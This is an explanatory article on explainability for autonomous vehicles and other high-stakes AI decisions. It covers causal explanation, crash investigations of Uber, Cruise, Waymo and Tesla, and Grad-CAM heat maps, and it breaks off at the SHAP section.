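# Explainability requirements for autonomous vehicles and other high-stakes AI decisions: what explanation can and cannot deliver

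## What people ask for when they ask an AI system to explain itself

Explainability is an AI system's ability to give people reasons for what it does. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation broadly, as any intelligible information, in words or pictures, that serves as a reason or part of a reason for an outcome. The demand for explanations grew with machine learning. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules and can point to the line that produced a result. A neural network is trained by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody can find the reason for an output by reading the weights. Hospitals, lenders and courts now act on the outputs of models that patients, borrowers and defendants cannot inspect.

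Driving makes the problem harder. An automated driving system (the hardware and software that does all the driving without a human) makes many decisions a second, in public, and can injure people who never chose to use it. Such a system can still have a good safety record. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, an American insurers' research institute, found that the robotaxis of Waymo, the largest US operator, had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The institute also found that the federal system for monitoring such vehicles needs improvement. But after a crash, people want to know why that particular car did what it did, and they cannot learn that from a low crash rate.

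### One hard stop, five questions

Suppose a driverless taxi carrying a passenger at night brakes hard for a pedestrian, and the car behind hits it. Several people now want an explanation, but they mean different things by the word.

- The passenger wants to know whether it is safe to stay in.
- The engineer wants to know which part failed, if any did.
- The regulator wants to know whether the rest of the fleet will do it again.
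- The injured person, and perhaps later a court, wants to know who is at fault.
- The public wants to know whether the developer trained the system on scenes like this one.

The event is invented but ordinary. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved driverless Waymos and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, six times while the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. Hard braking can also injure people inside the car without a collision. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reports such injuries among test drivers.

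Passengers currently get very little explanation. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), the company's new vehicle has a voice assistant built on Google's Gemini model. The assistant is separate from the driving system and has no access to real-time driving data, so it has no basis for telling a rider why the car stopped. Wong's *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt* published the standing instructions for an earlier, unreleased version, which were found in the code of Waymo's app. Under these instructions, the assistant was never to attribute the driving to itself and, according to Dataconomy's *Waymo robotaxis may get Gemini AI in-car assistant* (2025), was to avoid explaining, confirming or denying specific driving events. There is a decent case for avoiding such explanations, since an assistant without the driving data could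 only guess, and the guess would sound authoritative. In-car displays do a little better: according to Omeiza's *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2022), some show what the sensors have detected and the car's planned path, but they don't answer "why", "why not" or "what if" questions.

Engineers have had better answers, at least when the system was built from separate components. From 2022 to 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated hard braking by the robotaxis of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) counts 7,632 hard-braking events, including appropriate braking, and finds that Cruise vehicles contributed to ten crashes. Cruise's recall filing named three possible causes. The software might mispredict the path of a road user following closely, the sensors might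 lose precision because that road user was so near, or the system might respond wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. Each cause gives engineers a part of the software to start working on, and the fix included changes to perception, prediction and planning.

Regulators ask about the whole fleet, because every car running the same software shares its faults. In April 2024, two test vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, braked hard within four days of each other, and a motorcyclist hit each one from behind. According to Zoox's chronology, on file with NHTSA, the first car braked unnecessarily for a cyclist alongside it, and the second braked because its software wrongly anticipated a collision as a motorcycle approached fast from behind. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024), which opened the case, extends the inquiry to similar rear-end scenarios and to the system's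 behaviour around vulnerable road users in crosswalks. The closing notice, NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), finds that Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries.

Zoox argued throughout that neither fault amounted to a safety defect, but it still recalled the software on 258 vehicles. Its explanation described the circumstances involved, including a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk (Claims Journal, 2025). NHTSA closed the case based on the recall and data showing that the hard braking had stopped. This was enough, or nearly enough, for the regulator, which needed to know when the fault occurs and whether the repair holds. NHTSA did not require an account of the network's internal workings to close the case.

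To decide who was at fault and should pay, a court would want the sensor recording as well as the operator's summary of it. The closest real match to the invented event took place in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025 (a separate case from the 2018 crash there, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian). Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Waymo's report to the regulator, describes an empty Waymo at 1:21 in the morning, slowing with its turn signal on and yielding to a pedestrian who was crossing a driveway entrance. A motorcycle hit its rear left corner while the Waymo was doing 8 mph. A passing car then struck the fallen rider, who died, and drove off. Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025) confirms the time and the order of events, but describes the Waymo simply as turning. The pedestrian, who was the reason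 for slowing down, comes from the company's narrative, though there is no particular reason to doubt it.

Operators do not always offer even a summary. In another of the crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, a Waymo began to move, stopped again, turned on its hazard lights and was hit from behind. The company's report gives no reason for the stop. Tesla redacts the whole narrative from its reports.

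Crash reports never address the public's question about training. They give the speed, the weather and the software version, but not how many night-time pedestrians the developer's training data contained, or how many of those scenes included a vehicle close behind. This matters because a learned system is least dependable in situations that its training data rarely covered. A car trained mostly on daylight scenes may handle a dark figure at the kerb badly even when no component is broken.

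### Why safety-critical fields demand explanations

The five questions rest on four older reasons for wanting an explanation, which medicine, credit and criminal justice share with driving.

One reason to ask for an explanation is to find faults that test scores do not reveal. For example, a driving model might learn to brake for the painted stripes of a crosswalk because pedestrians in its training data were nearly always standing on them. It would pass every test held at a crosswalk, then fail to stop for someone crossing in the middle of the block. An explanation of what the braking depends on could reveal this fault before anyone gets hurt.

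People also need to know the reasons for a decision in order to contest it. A rejected loan applicant can correct a wrong income figure only after learning that income counted in the decision. European data protection law gives people some right to an explanation of such automated decisions. When a car brakes hard, nobody has time to object, so any challenge comes afterwards and usually becomes a dispute about liability.

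On liability, Omeiza and colleagues draw on an older idea of accountability, in which one party demands reasons and redress, and the other must answer and, where necessary, accept responsibility. This is harder to apply to autonomous driving because different organisations may handle perception, planning, control and fleet management, and each can blame another. They cite the "Molly problem", a thought experiment from the International Telecommunication Union in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl crossing the road alone and there are no eyewitnesses. Investigators must then rely on the vehicle for whatever they learn. *2.8 Explainability*, by Omeiza and Kunze, quotes advice by Britain's National Physical Laboratory from a UK Law Commission paper that investigators should be able to interrogate the system after an incident, and that the vehicle should store key data from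 before, during and after it.

The last reason is trust, but more trust is an improvement only if the car deserves it. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025) sets the goal as justified calibration, meaning that a person's reliance on the vehicle should rise and fall with how well it performs. A soothing message after an unwarranted hard stop works against that goal. The paper adds that explanations cannot address every influence on trust, which also varies with personality, culture, news coverage and surrounding traffic.

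These purposes require different explanations. Omeiza and Kunze list eleven audiences, from passengers and pedestrians with reduced mobility to mechanics, auditors and insurers. The list includes accident investigators but not courts. The main tension, which Omeiza describes, is that an investigator needs a comprehensive and demonstrably correct account, while a passenger needs one that is short and easy to grasp. A log of every object within 100 metres would help the investigator but would be useless to a passenger deciding whether to get out.

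### What a person can read in three kinds of driving system

How much explanation is available at all depends on how the developer built the system.

A modular system has separate parts that pass readable data to one another. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) signals into a list of objects, with a type, position, speed and confidence for each. Prediction gives each object a few possible paths over the next few seconds, with a probability for each path. Planning compares candidate trajectories (paths with timing) and selects the one with the lowest total penalty for collision risk, traffic rule violations and discomfort. Control then works the brakes and steering. After the hard stop, an engineer can open the log and find, for example, a pedestrian 18 metres ahead with a 60% chance of entering the lane, and a table in which hard braking had a slightly lower penalty than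 gentle braking. If the pedestrian was standing still and facing away, the error lies in prediction. The log does not contain the reason for the 60%, because the prediction module is usually a neural network itself.

An end-to-end model is a single trained network that maps sensor input to a planned path. Its developer trains all the layers together on recorded human driving, in simulation, or both. A person can read the input and the planned path, but between them are only arrays of numbers, and no stage has to correspond to "pedestrian" or "likely to cross". Some developers have the network also output a list of detected objects, which helps, but the path does not necessarily depend on that list. Cruise attributed its braking fault to one cause in prediction and another in sensing, an explanation that the developer of an end-to-end model could not directly replicate. Omeiza and Kunze accordingly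 say that such models need separate explainer models to account for their decisions.

A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces both text and a driving path. It converts the camera images into the same kind of numerical units that represent words, then generates output one unit at a time. Many of these models first write a reasoning trace, which is text about a decision that comes before or alongside the action, such as "pedestrian stepping off the kerb on the right, braking". This is by far the easiest of the three designs to read, since a passenger could follow it without training. It is also the most likely to mislead, because the model has learned to produce text and a path that each fit the scene, and the two can agree even if the text did not influence the path.

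### Faithful and plausible explanations

Developers can get explanations from systems like these in two ways. They can use an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules about distance and closing speed, that is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. Or they can keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. A common post-hoc method is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output and often displays the scores as a heat map over the camera image.

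Omeiza and colleagues use "interpretable" for techniques that mostly developers can follow, and do not expect laypeople to understand them quickly. A system can also have an interpretable part without being interpretable as a whole. If a rule-based planner gets its object list from a neural network, its rules can show why the car braked for "pedestrian, 18 metres", but not why the network listed a pedestrian.

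An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the decision, and plausible if it seems right to a person. A car might brake for a cloud of steam that its planner has classified as an obstacle, while a pedestrian happens to be standing nearby. If the dashboard then shows "braking for pedestrian," the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A passenger who sees the pedestrian has no way to tell that the explanation is wrong, and the fault stays in the software and can cause the car to brake for steam again.

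Faithfulness and plausibility are independent, so researchers have to test them separately. According to Omeiza and Kunze, tests of faithfulness are mostly quantitative. A researcher changes the inputs and observes the output, or compares the explanation with a case where the true reason is known. Researchers test plausibility with user studies, in which people rate the explanations they see. Omeiza and Kunze report that research on driving has relied mostly on user studies. This is a serious imbalance, because passengers would also give a high rating to a convincing but wrong explanation.

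### Association, intervention and counterfactual

"The car braked because of the pedestrian" can mean three things, each requiring different evidence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged them as a ladder, from the easiest to establish to the hardest.

Association describes what tends to occur together with braking. Suppose a fleet's logs hold 1,000 scenes with a pedestrian near the road and 1,000 without. The car braked hard in 300 of the first group and 20 of the second. The probability of braking hard given a pedestrian, P(brake | pedestrian), is therefore 0.30, compared with 0.02 given no pedestrian. The faulty model that brakes for crosswalk stripes would produce the same gap, because pedestrians and stripes appear together.

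Intervention concerns how the braking changes if someone removes the pedestrian and leaves everything else in place. Pearl writes this as P(brake | do(no pedestrian)), where "do" marks a deliberate change rather than a difference observed in the records. An engineer takes the 1,000 pedestrian scenes, erases the pedestrian from the sensor data and runs the driving software again. If hard stops fall from 300 to about 20, the pedestrians were causing the extra braking. If 290 remain, something else was causing it, possibly the stripes. Researchers can do the same with a reasoning trace by altering the stated reason and measuring whether the trajectory changes. An intervention test is any procedure that deliberately changes one thing and measures whether the output changes.

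How cleanly an engineer can test the effect of removing an object depends on the system's design. In a modular system, the engineer can delete one entry from the object list, which tests the planner but bypasses perception. In an end-to-end model, the engineer has to repaint pixels and remove laser returns, and a clumsy edit may itself change the output because the network was never trained on images with a smudge in place of a person.

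Repairs are also interventions, but less controlled ones. Zoox told NHTSA that neither braking fault had recurred after 28 April 2024. But the company had put interim containment measures in place the day after each crash, and the corrected software didn't reach the test vehicles until 30 July. The containment measures account for the clean record over those three months, so that record provides little evidence about whether the diagnosis behind the software change was right.

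A counterfactual question is about one event, such as whether this car would have braked on this night if the pedestrian had not been there. An average over many scenes cannot answer it. Even if removing the pedestrian might prevent the stop in 95 scenes out of 100, this could be one of the other five, because a reflection off a parked van would have triggered the brakes by itself. To find out, the engineer reconstructs the actual conditions from the log, removes the pedestrian but keeps the van, the reflection and the wet road, and reruns the software version that was driving. This requires the full sensor recording, and a summary written after the crash cannot replace it. A counterfactual explanation states which change in the input would have changed the decision, for instance that the car would not have braked if the pedestrian had been standing a metre further from the kerb.

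A court usually needs a second counterfactual, whether the car behind would still have hit the taxi if the taxi had braked more gently. That can't be determined from the taxi's software alone, because it depends on the other driver's speed and following distance and on how quickly they would have reacted. The reaction time has to come from a model of human drivers.

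## Explaining a crash afterwards: Tempe, San Francisco and the school-bus recalls

Investigators have had to answer questions like these after real crashes, and one of the fullest public accounts they have given is of the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. An Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no enforcement powers (Education Week, 2026), adopted its report twenty months later.

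### Tempe: the last six seconds

Uber gave the investigators its data for the whole trip and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had picked up. Because the system was modular, the data included the label the software gave each object and the path it expected the object to take. The investigators used these labels and paths to build the timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which is shortened below.

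| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying put and following the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
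| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, directly ahead |

The SUV was traveling at about 44 mph. Its sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact, and the system kept tracking an object there until the SUV hit her, but it failed to predict where she was going.

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it, and from a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay still. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history, so each time it relabelled the woman, it lost the past positions that would have shown she had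 been walking across the road the whole time.

The changing labels stemmed from an assumption about where people walk. The NTSB says that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, which the design did not allow for. The software could in principle predict a mid-block crossing, but only from the measured speed of someone it had consistently labelled a pedestrian. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but repeated driving evidently reveals little about an assumption that the route seldom tests.

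At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency for the first time. It then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second the system was meant to check the hazard, or the operator was meant to take over, although the system did not alert her.

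Uber had also limited how hard the system could brake. It capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could build up at 5 m/s³. The car therefore needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its full permitted braking, but it had only 1.2 seconds left before impact. Tempe police calculated that the vehicle itself could average 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road. From 43 mph, or 19.3 m/s, the stopping distance at that rate is v²/2a = 19.3² ÷ 18, or about 21 metres, and roughly 22 metres remained. In theory, ignoring the short delay before brakes take effect, the car could just about have stopped even then. But when the system could not avoid a collision within its limits, the design did not let it brake hard just to reduce the impact. Instead, it sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact and started a plan to slow down gradually, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39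 mph.

This is close to the best explanation anyone could want of a machine's decision. Each step corresponds to a log entry or a design rule, and engineers could fix several of the steps directly. Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only reduce the force of a crash.

A log cannot show what would have happened under a different design, so someone has to simulate the crash with that design. Volvo did this with its own emergency braking, which was standard on the SUV but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. (Both companies thought the two radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems.) Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10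 mph in the other three. However, Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed.

According to Fortune (2019), Uber made a similar claim to the NTSB, saying that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had revised the software after studying this crash, so the claim is decent evidence that the repair works on this scene but much weaker evidence about how it would handle an unfamiliar pedestrian.

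### The cause that was not in the software

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. A camera inside the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet operators used to work with the system, but according to its log, she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Fortune reported that she was watching a video. Her explanation was plausible, but investigators could refute it because the tablet and the camera had been recording.

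The NTSB faulted Uber as well as the operator. It found that the company had assessed its risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and lacked adequate defences against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. Less than five months before the crash, as Fortune reports, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB also cited the woman's crossing while impaired by drugs and weak oversight by Arizona's transportation department. A complete account of the software would have left out nearly all of this. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, however the software labelled the woman.

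The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. An engineer or a regulator can learn a great deal from the report, but a family suing for compensation has to prove its case with other evidence.

The NTSB also wanted regulators to learn more before a crash. It recommended that NHTSA require companies testing automated driving systems on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and NHTSA (2020) repeats this recommendation in its reply. NHTSA did not impose that requirement, but in 2021 it ordered operators to report crashes, an order Cruise broke in 2023.

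### San Francisco: the car that moved again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman crossing at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and drove away. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

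Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the car had moved again, and the findings came out in January 2024. Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions and stay put after others, because a car that sits in a traffic lane after a minor bump is itself a hazard. The system misread this collision as an impact to the side of the car, which called for pulling over. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them, so its model of the scene did not include a person under the car.

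This explanation is about as good as the one for Tempe, and it led to an equally direct fix. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

Cruise's disclosure was much worse than its engineering. Its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when company representatives began meeting officials. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, reported that in several of these meetings they tried to play the full video over poor internet connections and did not say aloud that the car had dragged anyone, expecting officials to see it for themselves. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the first stop, and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators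 more than any plan to deceive.

Accounts of the meetings conflict, but Cruise's early written crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. That November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. California's Public Utilities Commission had already penalised it $112,500 for withholding information.

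None of these three penalties was for the misreading of the collision. Together they came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a General Motors subsidiary. Losing the right to operate hurt Cruise far more. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing safety and misrepresentation. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

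In those first meetings, the officials needed one sentence telling them that the car had moved again with a woman beneath it. They would then have known what to ask next, without having to understand how the software sorts collisions into types. Playing a video over a bad connection was no substitute, even if it was complete.

### School buses: a good explanation and a fault that came back

Waymo's failures with school buses are harder to attribute to concealment, because the company found a cause, explained it in some detail and fixed it. Its cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the fix.

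Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is showing its red lights or stop arm while children get on or off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report that a driverless Waymo had driven around such a bus in Atlanta. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

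Waymo gave its explanation on 10 December in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes determined that it might be in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path. The older features had not caused this problem before the new predictions began to trigger them.

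This explanation of the fault is useful because it names the release, the two functions that interacted and the circumstances in which they did so. It also allows an intervention test. If engineers restore the old prediction method and replay the same encounters, the cars should stay where they are. Waymo's repair stopped the software from prioritizing a clear path for the bus over remaining stationary, and the company installed it on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

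The last of those citations dates from 14 November, when some cars may still have been running the old software, so it is weak evidence about whether the repair worked. Later incidents raise more doubt about the repair. On 24 November, an NHTSA official, Topka (2025), emailed Waymo about 19 violations that the Austin school district had documented. In the email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka asked whether the company had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and whether it had a suitable fix. On 3 December, NHTSA sent a formal request, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), as part of its effort to find out how far the problem extended. By then, The Washington Times (2025) reports, Austin officials could point to at least three incidents after Waymo finished the update.

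NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the best-documented incident, which happened on 12 January 2026. An empty, oncoming Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five ordinary cars also passed the bus during that stop.

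To a bystander, this would look just like the previous autumn's violations. But Waymo's explanation of those does not seem to cover it, because this time the car moved off after a person gave it a wrong answer. As in Tempe, the system depended on a human backup that failed. An investigator would have questions unrelated to the August change to prediction: why the software needed a worker's answer, what the worker could see on the screen, and why a single "No" was enough to override a stop the car had already made correctly.

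In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall repair was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency says that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, and that it will look for the causes. By early December, neither NHTSA nor the NTSB, whose own investigation covers the Austin incidents, had announced a conclusion.

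Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is encouraging, but citations are a poor measure of improvement, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires somebody to record the violation and somebody to pursue it. According to Waymo's recall filing, the first known event, on 22 September 2025, drew no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring.

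### What a company can say when a fault returns

For each incident after the fix, Waymo's engineers could check the log to see whether the software had again treated the car as an obstruction to the bus. If it had, the repair was incomplete; otherwise, a different fault was producing the same result, such as a missed stop arm or a wrong answer from a remote worker. They could also replay each scene on the software from before August, the faulty release and the repaired one to see which versions drive past the bus. These are explanations of a high standard, and a regulator can reasonably demand them.

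It is harder to promise that the behaviour will never return. The recall filing does not specify how much of the new prediction method Waymo's engineers wrote and how much the system learned from data. To the extent that it is learned, nobody has a list of the conditions under which it goes wrong, so they can't be checked one by one. The company can offer test results instead, but these leave more room for failure than they seem to.

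Suppose the repaired software correctly handles all 1,000 school-bus encounters in a replay test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.003. The result is therefore compatible with three failures per 1,000 encounters, or six violations a week for a fleet that meets 2,000 stopped buses a week. These numbers are invented because Waymo reported only "successful validation" in its filing, without the number of encounters or the pass mark. A regulator would need both figures to judge whether a repair was adequate, and would probably find them more useful than a longer account of the cause.

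Later software updates could also introduce new faults, as the August update did when it changed how an existing feature behaved. It is unclear whether Waymo's freeway recalls are an example. In June 2026, according to NHTSA, the company recalled software that could let its cars drive at speed into closed freeway construction zones, and it restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company announced two more recalls in November, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over places where people direct traffic by hand. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) notes that California had barred the cars from its freeways a few days earlier. The June and November descriptions overlap, but that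 doesn't establish that the same defect caused both recalls.

### Secrets from the public and secrets from the regulator

Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the school-bus problem is because, according to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA's public filing marks both the total number of incidents and the manufacturer's count as confidential. Readers can see that "most" incidents came after the fix, but not whether that means 15 or 150.

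Tesla has asked for far more secrecy over the Cybercab, its robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. Tesla put the first Cybercabs into service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit examines the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, including the extent to which Tesla decided that certain standards do not apply to the car. A week later the agency sent Tesla 21 requests, to be answered under oath. One concerned a braking standard that requires the driver to work the service brakes with a foot control, which the Cybercab does not have.

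Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that Tesla's public response consists of one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Tesla does not explain there why the answers qualify as confidential. Under NHTSA's rules, a company has to justify such a claim to the agency in writing, and the agency can reject it, so the answers could still become public.

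Some secrecy is defensible, because test data and design drawings can be valuable to competitors, and a company that expects everything to be published may tell the regulator less. But these reasons make it difficult to justify a claim that the entire file is confidential. How a car without a brake pedal satisfies a rule about brake pedals is presumably at least partly a question of how to interpret the rule. Other manufacturers and anyone deciding whether to ride in the car would need to know the answer.

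NHTSA has Tesla's answers, so this failing differs from Cruise's, which left the regulator itself uninformed. The audit did not follow a crash, and its known questions concern controls and mirrors, so it provides almost no evidence about whether anyone can explain Tesla's driving software. It does show that a company can explain itself fully to a regulator, under oath, without anyone else learning what it said.

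### Records, access, candour and a second run

The detailed records in these cases came mostly from systems that the companies had built for their own purposes, though the UN driving regulation of 2026 makes data recorders mandatory. In Tempe, the Volvo's standard modules recorded only how the vehicle moved in the 8 to 15 seconds around the impact. Uber's system held the labels and predicted paths, and without those the NTSB could have said that the car braked too late but not why. The Volvo data were still useful as a check, and investigators found Uber's figures for the car's movements consistent with them. In Austin, cameras on the school buses film vehicles that pass the stop arm, so the school district could similarly count violations without relying on Waymo. In San Francisco, the officials in those first meetings had no comparable records to check what Cruise chose to tell them.

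Investigators had the most access in Tempe, where they had data from the whole trip and could ask for a playback. But for a rerun with different braking or software, they still depended on Volvo to simulate its own braking and on Uber to vouch for its own new software. Similarly, an outside investigator would need Waymo's software to find out whether the current version would still drive past the bus of 12 January. Regulators could reduce this dependence without taking possession of any company's code by choosing the scenes and the changes themselves and watching the company run them. This could also catch important scenes that even an honest company might miss when choosing its own tests.

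Candour is the hardest of these to ensure through rules, because a company must volunteer information before anyone knows to ask for it. Penalties like those against Cruise help, but they came about a year after the crash.

### The same crashes with an end-to-end model

If an end-to-end model had been driving in Tempe, investigators would still have had the camera and laser recordings, the speed, and the trajectory the network planned at each moment. They could have shown that the planned path kept heading for the place where the woman was about to be. But the timeline would have lacked labels and predictions unless the developer had trained the network to output them too. Without them, investigators could not have told from the log whether the network had failed to detect her at all or had detected something and planned as if it would stay still, and those two faults need different repairs.

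Experiments could have recovered part of the answer. An engineer could have replayed the recording without the bicycle, in daylight, or with a crosswalk painted on the road, and checked whether the car braked earlier. If the edits themselves had not disrupted the network, this would have shown which features of the scene the braking depended on. It probably would not have uncovered a rule as specific as discarding a person's past positions whenever her label changes.

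That matters most for the repair. Uber's engineers could change that rule and leave the rest of the system alone. The developer of an end-to-end model would more likely retrain it with extra scenes of people crossing mid-block, guessing that the training data had too few. Retraining might well fix the fault, but it can also change how the car behaves in scenes unrelated to pedestrians, so the developer would have to test those again. Waymo's explanation also depends on a readable judgement inside the software, that the car might be impeding the bus. Without that judgement, Waymo might have been able to report only that after the August release its cars sometimes left too early.

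An end-to-end model would have left other parts of the record intact. Developers can put fixed rules around such a model, and if Uber had made its one-second delay one of them, the log would still have shown it. The NTSB would also have had the same evidence for the probable cause, because that evidence came from a camera pointed at the operator, the tablet's log and the way Uber ran its tests.

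## Heat maps and feature rankings: what attribution methods show about a driving model

Engineers can use feature attribution to investigate what made an end-to-end model brake, without retraining the model. The two best-known methods are Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map over the camera image, and SHAP, which produces a ranked list of inputs. Anyone can read the results, which probably explains much of the methods' popularity. It is harder to establish whether the results are faithful to the model, and that depends a good deal on how each method calculates them.

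### How Grad-CAM draws a heat map

A gradient measures how much an output changes when one of the numbers feeding into it changes slightly. Grad-CAM uses gradients from inside a convolutional network, which scans an image for learned patterns. The network's last scanning layer produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording how strongly one pattern appears in each part of the image. The calculation then has four steps.

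1. The engineer picks an output to explain, such as the score for "brake hard".
2. The software computes the gradient of that score with respect to every cell of every grid, then averages the gradients within each grid. This gives each grid a weight.
3. It multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the grids together.
4. It sets negative values to zero, stretches the result to the size of the image and colours it in.

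In the faulty model that brakes for crosswalk stripes rather than for people, suppose one grid responds to stripes and has a weight of 0.8, while another responds to upright figures and has a weight of 0.1. In a cell covering the stripes, the grids have values of 5 and 1, so the heat is 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.1. In a cell covering the pedestrian's upper body, the values are 0 and 6, so the heat is only 0.6. The map is much hotter over the stripes than over the pedestrian, which gives the engineer good reason to suspect the fault.

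In real scenes, a heat map may not separate nearby objects. If a grid 14 cells wide covers an image 1,400 pixels wide, each cell is 100 pixels across and can hold both a distant pedestrian and the crosswalk stripes under her feet. The map also shows only where the network was sensitive. Heat over a parked van could mean that the network treated the van as an obstacle, or as something a child might run out from behind. Finally, gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, but after a hard stop people usually want to know the effect of a large one, such as removing the pedestrian.

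### How SHAP divides the credit

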